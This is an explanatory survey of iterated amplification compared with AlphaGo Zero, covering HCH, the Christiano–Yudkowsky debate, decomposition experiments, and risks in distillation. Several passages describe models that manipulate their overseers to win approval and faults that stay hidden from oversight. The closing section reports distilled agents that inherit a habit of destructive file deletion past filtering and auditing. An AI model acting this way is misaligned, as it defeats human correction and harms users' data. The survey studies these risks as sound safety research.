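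AlphaGo Zero's slow process, the tree search, chooses the next branch in every position by a fixed rule that DeepMind wrote. In iterated amplification's slow process, H decides what to ask about each question, so the method applies to far more than games but is harder to automate. The model H′ automates these decisions by imitating H, and it has no equivalent in AlphaGo Zero. If H′ imitates H badly, the amplification step gets worse. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) suggests dropping the separate model and letting the main model take the human's place some of the time, more often when it is confident.

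Amplification is also much shallower than AlphaGo Zero's search, which runs 1,600 simulations per move. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, one round of amplification called X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each and went only one level deep. Any further depth came from repeated training. AlphaGo Zero still searches when it plays a match, whereas iterated amplification is meant to produce an X that works alone. AlphaGo Zero's closest equivalent to a finished X is its network without search, which is far weaker than the full program.

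X does not have to reason in the way that H split the question. In the eight-item example, σ takes item 1 round a cycle of five items, so 13 applications have the same effect as 3. X receives the whole permutation at once, while H′ sees only questions and replies, so X could learn to find the cycle and never halve an exponent. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. The drawback for safety is that a person may understand and approve every step of the decomposition and still not know how X arrives at its answers.

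### Copying answers or earning approval

X can learn from the amplified process by imitation or by reward. With imitation, X learns to give the same answers to questions as the amplified process. AlphaGo Zero's network learns its move probabilities this way, and Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments.

In reward-based distillation, X answers first and the amplified process scores the answer. William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes the target as the answer that gets the most approval when the overseer considers how well it answers the question. The overseer can split up this evaluation like any other question. For the transit system, X would write a recommendation, copies of X would check its cost figures and forecasts, and H would combine their findings into a score.

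Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications will need rewards. One attraction of rewards is that people often recognise a good idea they could not have come up with. As Hubinger points out, a model that seeks approval might find arguments no human would have produced, and it may also learn more efficiently from scores than from examples.

But the model may find answers that merely sound convincing, a weakness that thumbs-up ratings share. Amplification should make H harder to fool, since H has help with checking, but training still rewards X whenever it succeeds in fooling H. If rewards turn out to be necessary, iterated amplification will resemble AlphaGo Zero less closely than the 2018 experiments suggest, because AlphaGo Zero never trains its network to get high ratings from the search.

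*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) (IDA is another name for iterated amplification) draws on the researcher Abram Demski to distinguish two kinds of agent by when the human judges them. One tries to get a high rating from a person at the end, so it has a reason to manipulate that person along the way. The other submits each plan to the person as they are now, and a plan to brainwash them would score badly. Christiano favoured the second kind, which he called approval-directed.

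The 2026 post supports that idea but rejects iterated amplification as a way of achieving it, and raises two difficulties. First, an agent might consider billions of plans, so a learned substitute such as H′ would have to judge them, and it might judge differently from the real person. Second, a person cannot judge a nanotechnology plan whose central concepts they have never encountered. Iterated amplification addresses the second difficulty by letting the judge ask copies of X to explain the concepts, but this works only if the explanations are honest and H can follow them.

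### HCH, the limiting case

If imitation were perfect at every step and training went on forever, X would answer each question exactly as H would with X's help. Christiano had already described this fixed point of amplification in January 2016, in a post he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

The post imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. No real system can reach HCH because, as Hubinger notes, it would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

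HCH produces nothing if Hugh only passes questions on. One reader asked how the recursion could stop, and another replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split up only what he can't. To prove a theorem, for example, Hugh might see that three lemmas would be enough and send each to a copy, who might split it again. Copies in different branches could prove the same lemma thousands of times, but the proofs would eventually come back up the tree.

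When every subquestion is smaller than its parent, as in the permutation task, the process must end and HCH has exactly one answer to each question. Otherwise, many versions of HCH can fit the definition. In the shortest-path task, H asks X the same question that H is trying to answer, so the definition alone does not determine the reply. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Every copy would return it because the copy below had done so, which would be consistent with the definition. Christiano agreed that such solutions can exist, and said that the designer would have to rule them out rather than count on the method to find the right one.

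A commenter proposed a finite version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and sends ten questions to the level below. That adds up to about 1.1 billion people and some three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this arrangement might "go from no calculus to general relativity" if the copies could refer to one another's work, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted it because one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus.

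Safety researchers find HCH attractive because it contains only people. Hubinger argues that designers who control who those people are and what instructions they follow have some hope of making the whole arrangement safe, though the people could still go wrong by accident or on purpose. Reward-based distillation loses this advantage because its limit is a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is optimized for the approval of the part of the tree below it. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree. One way to recover HCH is to have H decide on an answer before seeing the model's, and then score the model only on how close it came. The model is then no longer rewarded for surprising H with a better idea.

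Christiano had defined practical versions of both in 2016. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In the other, a reinforcement learner maximises the rating given by a person who can consult the same learner. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano's intuition was that the reward-maximising version could probably match its algorithm's full ability and the predicting version probably could not. He was unsure whether either would keep reflecting the person's judgement. If Hugh refused to act on arguments he did not understand, the system would be safer but less capable.

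## Whether consulting copies improves answers as search improves moves

Both training loops need a slow process that decides better than the fast model it calls. Otherwise the model gains nothing by copying the process. A theorem from reinforcement learning gives conditions under which tree search meets this requirement. Iterated amplification has no such theorem and relies on an assumption about how well copies of a model can work together. Researchers have since tested versions of that assumption on people and language models.

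### Why search improves a policy

Take a player who follows a policy π against a fixed opponent. Write V(s) for the player's chance of winning from position s, and Q(s, a) for the chance of winning if the player makes move a now and follows π afterwards. This Q is the true value of a move, whereas the Q in AlphaGo Zero's search is an estimate. Now suppose that in every position a second policy π′ chooses moves that are, on average, at least as good by this measure:

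Σ_a π′(a | s) · Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

The policy improvement theorem guarantees that a player who follows π′ for the whole game wins at least as often, from every position, as one who follows π. The theorem is useful because its condition concerns only one move at a time, as Q assumes that the player returns to π afterwards, and the proof extends the result to the whole game. By the condition, a player who uses π′ for one move and then π does at least as well as one who uses π throughout. Using π′ for the second move as well can't make things worse, since the condition also holds in the position where that move comes. Repeating this step until the game ends replaces every π move with a π′ move.

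Always playing the move with the highest Q is guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if the player knows the true Q rather than an estimate. The theorem also assumes a fixed opponent, but AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, so its opponent changes during training. The theorem therefore explains why search should help but doesn't prove that self-play must keep improving.

Tree search doesn't simply play the move with the highest estimated value. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what it does instead. The share of visits that each move receives comes close to the set of probabilities y that maximises

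Σ_a Q(s, a) · y_a − λ · KL(p, y)

Here Q is the search's estimate and p is the network's list of move probabilities. The first term is the average estimated value of a move chosen with probabilities y. The second is a penalty for moving y away from p. KL(p, y) is the sum of p_a log(p_a / y_a) over all moves. It is zero when y equals p, and it grows without limit as y_a approaches zero for any move where p_a is above zero. Maximising value minus a penalty of this kind is called regularised policy optimisation, and researchers already used it to train policies without search.

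The weight of the penalty depends on the number of simulations N and the number of legal moves k:

λ = c · √N / (k + N)

The penalty for departing from the network's policy shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. A short search therefore stays close to the network's opinion, and a longer one relies more on its own value estimates. DeepMind designed the Q + U rule by hand, without this theory in mind, but Grill and colleagues showed that the move with the highest Q + U is also the one where an extra visit raises the penalized objective fastest. Each simulation is therefore a small step toward maximizing that objective.

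The visit shares only approximate the exact solution, and they do so poorly when there are few simulations. Grill and colleagues tried the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with five simulations per move, the exact version learned faster and ended with higher scores than the version using visit shares. At about 24 simulations, the two performed comparably.

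This result describes how search uses its value estimates and leaves open whether they are right. Suppose a position has two legal moves, to which the network gives equal probability. Move A truly wins 60% of the time and move B 40%, so a player who chooses at random wins 50%. The search, however, estimates A at 0.3 and B at 0.5. Before any search, the player simply follows the network, as the first row shows. The formula gives the other rows, with c set to 1 and the estimates kept fixed:

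| Simulations | Probability of playing B | True chance of winning | The same with correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 69% | 46% | 54% |
| 100 | 81% | 44% | 56% |
| 1,600 | 94% | 41% | 59% |

If the network's value estimates are wrong, extra simulations make the player worse, and training would then teach the network to prefer worse moves. In Go, a longer search usually improves the estimates too, because it looks further ahead and sometimes reaches finished games. Iterated amplification needs another source of accurate evaluations.

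### The weaker requirement for copies

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption, which they did not try to prove, is that a human can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than a single copy. Any improvement is enough, even 10% from ten copies. A company that hired ten people to get 10% more done would go bankrupt, but distillation limits this waste to training.

A very simple procedure might meet this requirement. One copy of X lists considerations that bear on a question, other copies investigate each one, and a final copy answers after reading the findings. Christiano and colleagues expect this last copy to answer better than one that never saw the findings.

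They also compare the problem to organising a team of people, and argue that copies are easier to organise. Copies can work one after another, so they can handle tasks that can't be done in parallel. Each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, so nobody has to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. Human organisations have all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

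Consulting copies only has to improve answers slightly, but it has to do so repeatedly, because training reaches its fixed point once the copies stop helping. Consulting copies can also make answers worse, just as search can make moves worse. If five copies vote on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time when each copy is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to share mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting. Decomposition is supposed to keep voting from making answers worse by asking the copies easier questions, on which they are reliable.

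### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that if consulting copies lets the larger process do things no single copy can, that is exactly where alignment would be lost.

Yudkowsky started from a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He illustrated it by reversing a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so well that the room gives sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued from this that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky was willing to say that the room as a whole understands Chinese. But then the person inside has no say in what the room expresses, and couldn't even get it to order a dish they like, because their good intentions affect only what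 they understand.

Yudkowsky thought amplification had the same structure. Christiano had described people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, none of whom understands the whole. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. Each person was limited to one day because training needs many examples, and spending a month on each would take too long.

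He then asked how such a system would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method uses second derivatives, which measure how the slope of the loss changes, without computing the full table of them (the Hessian). Each worker starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. A worker who hasn't studied calculus might grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. Yudkowsky doubted that any metaphor could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to build with it, or that people without calculus would come up with such a metaphor.

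The system can't reach the invention if the workers handle only ideas that each of them can grasp in a day. To reach it, they would have to carry out the steps of a program they didn't understand, like clerks operating a computer by hand. Letting honest clerks change steps they disliked wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

Yudkowsky saw a further danger if the system found ideas by trying many possibilities and keeping those the workers approved of. In his view, a search much more capable than the workers would by default discover ways to manipulate them. That would bring the problem of training on ratings back into the process meant to avoid it.

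Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can jointly carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification works only if ability can grow without such a search. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can decompose thinking. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and running the experiment. Hessian-free optimisation could not serve as a test, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

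The reply answers the claim that alignment can't survive combination by giving a condition under which it would. But somebody has to check that condition, and it's unclear who could when nobody sees the whole system. Christiano proposed having a more capable overseer inspect how the model reaches its answers, which he described as a hard problem in its own right.

Yudkowsky's example assumes that each worker has to learn its mathematics from scratch every day, but a language model learns calculus in training, before anyone consults it. His argument holds up better than the example, but it needs an idea that a single copy can't grasp even with that knowledge. If such ideas matter, the same dilemma arises with them.

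### Decomposition by people

The research organisation Ought tested decomposition on human volunteers. It called this work factored cognition and asked when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small part of the problem.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a relay programming project, in which programmers collaborated on mathematical puzzles. Each programmer worked for about ten minutes and then left the problem to the next. One puzzle of this type asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. Under the forum post *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalled a puzzle that required a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle, but somebody still had to notice that the puzzle needed it, which is the harder part of decomposition.

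Ought (2020) later tested whether people can check an argument one step at a time. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if the combined estimates for every step were high enough.

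Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations, and at depth 2, they also saw subclaims linking the quotations to the claim.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-off for acceptance separately at each depth after seeing the results. The bare claims scored 55% even though the judges could only guess at them. With three other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

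The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The rest of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them had finished college, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. In another case the argument contained a small logical leap, which the rebuttal could not point out because it could consist only of quotations.

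Ought proposed deeper trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the rebutter's own words, and expected that a tree of depth 5 would reliably settle many more claims. The trial stopped well short of that. It was also easier than amplification in one respect, because the experts had read the whole review before they split up the argument. The trial therefore tested whether isolated people can check a case prepared by someone who has read everything.

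### Teams of language models

Language models make it possible to run such tests with actual copies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. An agent here is a language model that works in repeated steps and can use tools such as web search. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. Each team had the same total step limit as a single agent.

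The researchers tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, they debate one another. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work, checks it and combines the results. A hybrid team adds some discussion among the workers. The centralised team is closest to amplification, with a model doing H's job.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a centralised team |
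|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The average change over all tasks and team types was −0.3%, but results varied very widely. In financial analysis, all four kinds of team beat a single agent. One agent in a team can study regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. The single agent searched one source after another and did not cover enough material.

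In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the blocks in place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the materials to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was needed, because the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the materials. The team spent its limited steps on messages. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse than one agent.

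Checking by a coordinator appears to limit the damage from a worker's mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated, from the extra work that failures caused, that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Measured by how many tasks went wrong, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Kim and colleagues also used a statistical model of their results to derive a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but the evidence for this threshold is weak. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test in the original study. If the threshold were real, it would be a problem for iterated amplification, because X is supposed to keep improving and the copies would help it less and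 less.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. On average across their main comparisons, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted that the team would do better, its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower.

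This team had a serious design flaw. The agent that planned the work had never seen the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the planner's orders to change a record. The study is therefore better evidence that splitting up a job can go badly wrong than that it has to.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares teams with a single model on questions whose answers require several facts in a chain. Each team had the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) for reasoning as the single model. The single model was the best or statistically tied with the best, except at a budget too small for any useful reasoning. Some apparent wins by teams came from Gemini's budget controls, which let several calls reason at greater length than one call did.

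Their explanation uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything that a single model has read and worked out so far, M a message written from C, and Y the right answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it came from. Anyone who holds C could write the message M themselves and then decide as its recipient would, so having C can't be a disadvantage. The argument assumes that the single model makes perfect use of C. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and a team that filters the material first can then catch up or pull ahead.

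Comparisons that give both sides equal computing are stricter than Christiano's requirement, which allows ten copies to use ten times the computing. Yang and Shi removed the limit on computing in the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain. The team then at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It therefore failed even the standard of helping at all, though the design flaw applies here too. The financial analysis teams clearly meet that standard.

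A team of copies also has to do better than other uses of the same computing power. If a single copy that thinks for longer does as well, it can supply the training target instead. Christiano suggested longer thinking in his 2017 post. But H would then have no small subquestions to examine and no answers to combine, and combining answers is how H's values are supposed to enter the training.

A single model can also take on the roles of a team of agents without retraining. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn those roles into a library of skills from which one agent chooses. The agent performed nearly as well as the team and used far fewer tokens. Once the library passed a certain size, the agent began to choose badly, mainly because some skills were too similar to tell apart. Grouping the skills into a hierarchy helped.

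None of these experiments reproduces Christiano's set-up. A model directed the work instead of a person, and the researchers didn't train the models further, whereas X would train on the subquestions that H asks. Training should make the copies better at answering their subquestions, but it wouldn't remove the dependencies between steps that hurt the teams' performance in Minecraft.

Decomposition helps most when the parts are independent and someone can check and combine the results, especially if there is too much material for one model to use well. It does harm when each step depends on the exact outcome of the last, or when one agent can already see everything it needs. The transit question involves both kinds of work. Copies of X could estimate construction costs from comparable projects, much as the financial teams read company filings. Drawing up a timetable is more like planning in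 Minecraft, because moving one train affects every connection after it. H would do better to give the whole timetable to one copy, but would then know less about how that copy produced it.

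## What is lost when a network imitates the slower process

A network that copies a slower process usually ends up weaker than the process, as happened with AlphaGo Zero's network and with X in the permutation task. If the copy loses only skill, another round of amplification may restore that skill. If the copy also becomes less aligned, the damage could spread, because the next amplified system consists of copies of that model.

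### Trying to win and being able to win

People rarely ask whether a Go program is aligned, since they judge it only by how often it wins. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, distinguished alignment from capability. An aligned Go program is one whose play is best explained as trying to win, even if it loses to moderately skilled opponents. A capable but misaligned program is very good at steering games towards something else. A programmer could build one by running tree search on a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. The search would be good at reaching highly rated positions, whether or not they won the game.

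Mennen pointed out that AlphaGo Zero has a mild form of this problem. If its network overrates a bad position, the search looks for ways to reach it. But the search also examines the positions that follow, finds that they are worse than expected, and corrects the rating. Mennen concluded that search makes the program both more capable and more aligned. Retraining should reduce both, because the network only approximates what the search found. AlphaGo Zero improved overall, so the gains from search must have exceeded the losses from retraining.

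Mennen thought iterated amplification should copy this pattern. Designers need to make sure that each amplification corrects any problems caused by the previous distillation. They don't need to eliminate the loss of alignment in distillation, and doing so may be impossible.

Even a small average loss per round can add up if amplification cannot repair some of it. Suppose each distillation makes the model misbehave on another 2% of questions, and each amplification repairs half of the existing misbehaviour. After successive distillations the model misbehaves on 2%, 3% and 3.5% of questions, and the rate levels off at 4%. Now suppose that amplification can never repair one in twenty of the new faults. These permanent faults add only 0.1 percentage points per round, but after 40 rounds they affect 4% of questions, more than the repairable faults do.

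Mennen explains how search corrects a wrong rating in Go, where the results of finished games also help. For iterated amplification, Mennen says only that amplification increases alignment "because of the human overseer", but an overseer can correct only the faults they notice.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique explains why some faults might stay hidden. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, a property Yudkowsky called X, by running it and counting its moves. The developer also wants the program to do nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it emits mobile phone signals. No simple test can rule out every unwanted behavior, because nobody can list every one. A careless team can train only on the test for X and ignore problems that a careful team has to solve. Yudkowsky guessed that such problems would together add about two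 years to development.

Christiano's scheme interested Yudkowsky because an exact copy of a person would produce outputs with exactly the same properties as the person's own. A system trained to earn the person's approval could produce outputs with any extra property that the person fails to notice.

Real copies are inexact, and Yudkowsky asked how quickly the protection disappears as they get worse. He would consider a copy of Christiano fairly safe if its designers knew that the only difference was that it was five IQ points less intelligent. But a copy that merely passes for human in conversation could have any dangerous property that people can't detect. The problem also compounds, because from the second round onwards the model imperfectly copies a system that is itself made of imperfect copies.

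Yudkowsky added that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. A model that could imitate people closely enough to be safe would therefore probably be powerful enough to be dangerous, and its designers would have to trust it to imitate people before they had any reason to.

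Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but wasn't plausible, and he had never meant to rely on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place" and wanted to arrange training so that even a much less intelligent copy would be aligned. He was mainly concerned about copies working towards harmful goals, and a copy can make many mistakes without doing that. Preventing harmful goals would require solving two further problems, informed oversight and reliability.

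Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the difficulty of having a strong agent reward a weaker one for each output. This works if the weaker agent can't foresee where the stronger one will misjudge an output, which is hard to guarantee even when the overseer is smarter. In the Rubik's Cube example, a model that wrote the program might know what an odd line of code is for, while a better programmer who sees only the finished code might miss it. To let the overseer inspect the model's reasoning, Christiano suggested training a second model that shares the first one's weights and explains what the first one did.

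A model could do well on almost every question and still be unreliable because it behaves disastrously on a few. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post by a researcher Christiano mentored at OpenAI, adopts Christiano's requirement that a model be good on average and acceptable in every case. In early 2018, Christiano described three techniques that might meet this requirement.

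In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and developers train the model on what it finds. The search can never be complete. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 25th would then take about a year and the 40th about 35,000 years, but the real world may be varied enough to trigger that failure anyway.

Verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to harm, but a proof needs an exact definition of harm, and nobody has one. Christiano suggested that the amplified overseer could stand in for the definition. One reader objected that verification usually involves checking the definition as often as needed, and each check with an amplified overseer takes a lot of computation. Christiano replied that the overseer would need only somewhat more computation than the model itself.

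The third technique, transparency, means examining the model's internal workings. Christiano argued that training makes a model competent only at things it practises, so a model that could do harm competently must use machinery that runs during training, where inspectors could find it. Developers who train away every fault they can see risk being left with hidden ones. Christiano thought that developers who weren't confident in their methods should treat finding such a fault as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

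Christiano considered all three techniques very difficult but saw no convincing reason they must fail. He told Yudkowsky that a proof that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed. Mennen's more relaxed view of distillation has the same weakness, because the next amplification can repair a fault only if the overseer can find it.

### Whether safe copying can compete

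Solving these problems might make distillation too slow or too restrictive to be useful. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, the commenter Ofer accepted that Christiano's techniques could help make a copy safe, but found it implausible that the resulting systems would keep up with those of less careful developers. Ofer imagined taking a finished version of iterated amplification and replacing its safe distillation with the best unrestricted training available at the time. This version could use any kind of network and any search method, so Ofer expected it to outperform the original, probably by a lot.

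Ofer then imagined OpenAI building an artificial general intelligence as fast as it could on $10 million a year, and estimated how much longer an aligned one would take with iterated amplification:

| Time needed compared with the unrestricted project | Ofer's probability |
|---|---|
| At most 1.1 times as long | 3% |
| At most 2 times | 5% |
| At most 5 times | 10% |
| At most 10 times | 30% |
| At most 100 times | 60% |

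These figures assume that distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe, which may be a narrower scheme than Christiano had in mind. Ofer described the figures as very uncertain and knew of no strong evidence either way.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, held a similar view on the general grounds that a developer who optimises only for efficiency will probably get more of it than one who also optimises for safety. Wei Dai wondered whether to defer to Christiano, whose optimism rested on more detailed intuitions, but also worried that early research could never settle the matter, because if a safety method makes little progress, the goal may be impossible, the method may be wrong, or the researchers may have started too soon. Ofer thought that governments would probably have to step in. Christiano put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination"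 at about 50%. Wei Dai asked which risks and what period this number covered, but Christiano did not answer in the thread.

Distillation itself has not turned out to be a handicap. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among the projects that use it to produce smaller models. But these developers distil to save money and improve performance, so their work provides little evidence about Ofer's doubt, which was how much more it would take to know that nothing harmful had entered the copy.

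### Mistakes that survive an exact win signal

Mennen's description of a loop that corrects its own errors comes from games, where a computer can determine the winner exactly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu tested how far this correction goes by training AlphaZero-style programs on two games small enough for a solver to identify the best moves.

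One game was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a seven-column, six-row grid and try to line up four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square from a rectangle, removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses. Every Chomp position is either won or lost for the player about to move, and a correct move from a won position leaves the opponent in a lost one.

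| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Moves that matched the solver | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| The same from randomly generated positions | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Theoretically lost positions that the player went on to win | 14.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The program made a mistake on the first move of every game on both rectangular Chomp boards. It did much better on square boards, where Kong and colleagues show sample games in which it matched the solver on every winning turn. Square boards have a simple winning strategy that other rectangular boards lack. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirrors the opponent's moves.

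The last row of the table shows that a correct game result can be a misleading training signal. In 14.4% of the Connect Four positions that the solver evaluated as lost, the player about to move won anyway, because the opponent, which was the same program, missed the win. Training on those results would teach the network that lost positions were good. Self-play corrects a wrong evaluation only when the opponent plays well enough to exploit it.

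Kong and colleagues tested whether a better signal would help by adding a term to the training loss that favoured the solver's best moves. The program then played all 60 games perfectly on the larger Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the smaller one. In Connect Four it still played no perfect games, though it matched the solver on 84.9% of moves and made its first mistake later.

The study covers two small games and three training runs per setting. Kong and colleagues didn't vary the amount of search, so they can't tell how much of the failure comes from the training signal. The Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some "mistakes" in that game may only have delayed a win, but this doesn't apply to Chomp.

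Opponents can exploit mistakes like these. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The programs don't play Go well, but win by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. The attack also works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can learn to use it. The weakness persisted after training designed to remove it, which is a reason for caution about Christiano's first technique.

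### What passes unnoticed between language models

Distillation between language models can also pass on traits that nobody intended to copy. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often than before when asked for its own.

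*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect and extended it to politicians, but the results were uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B, about 78% of a student's answers named Trump after it was trained on a Trump-loving teacher's lists, against 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary lists. A simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Some animals became less popular after the training, however, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect.

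In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the additions were of middling size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's lists named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it saw the same standing instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so it doesn't answer this objection.

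The trait can be more harmful than a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing directories. They removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. To measure the effect of the training itself, they trained another student the same way from a teacher that had learned to choose reversible actions. They then gave all the models tasks in which deletion was possible but unnecessary.

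| | First choice was destructive, one-step test | Episodes that ended in destruction, test with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Results on the one-step test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Students still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete. Dang and colleagues also used LoRA, so the same doubt applies. But a language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one in 1,200, and the students still learned the habit. An overseer approving each of those plans would have found almost nothing to correct, so Mennen's condition would have failed.

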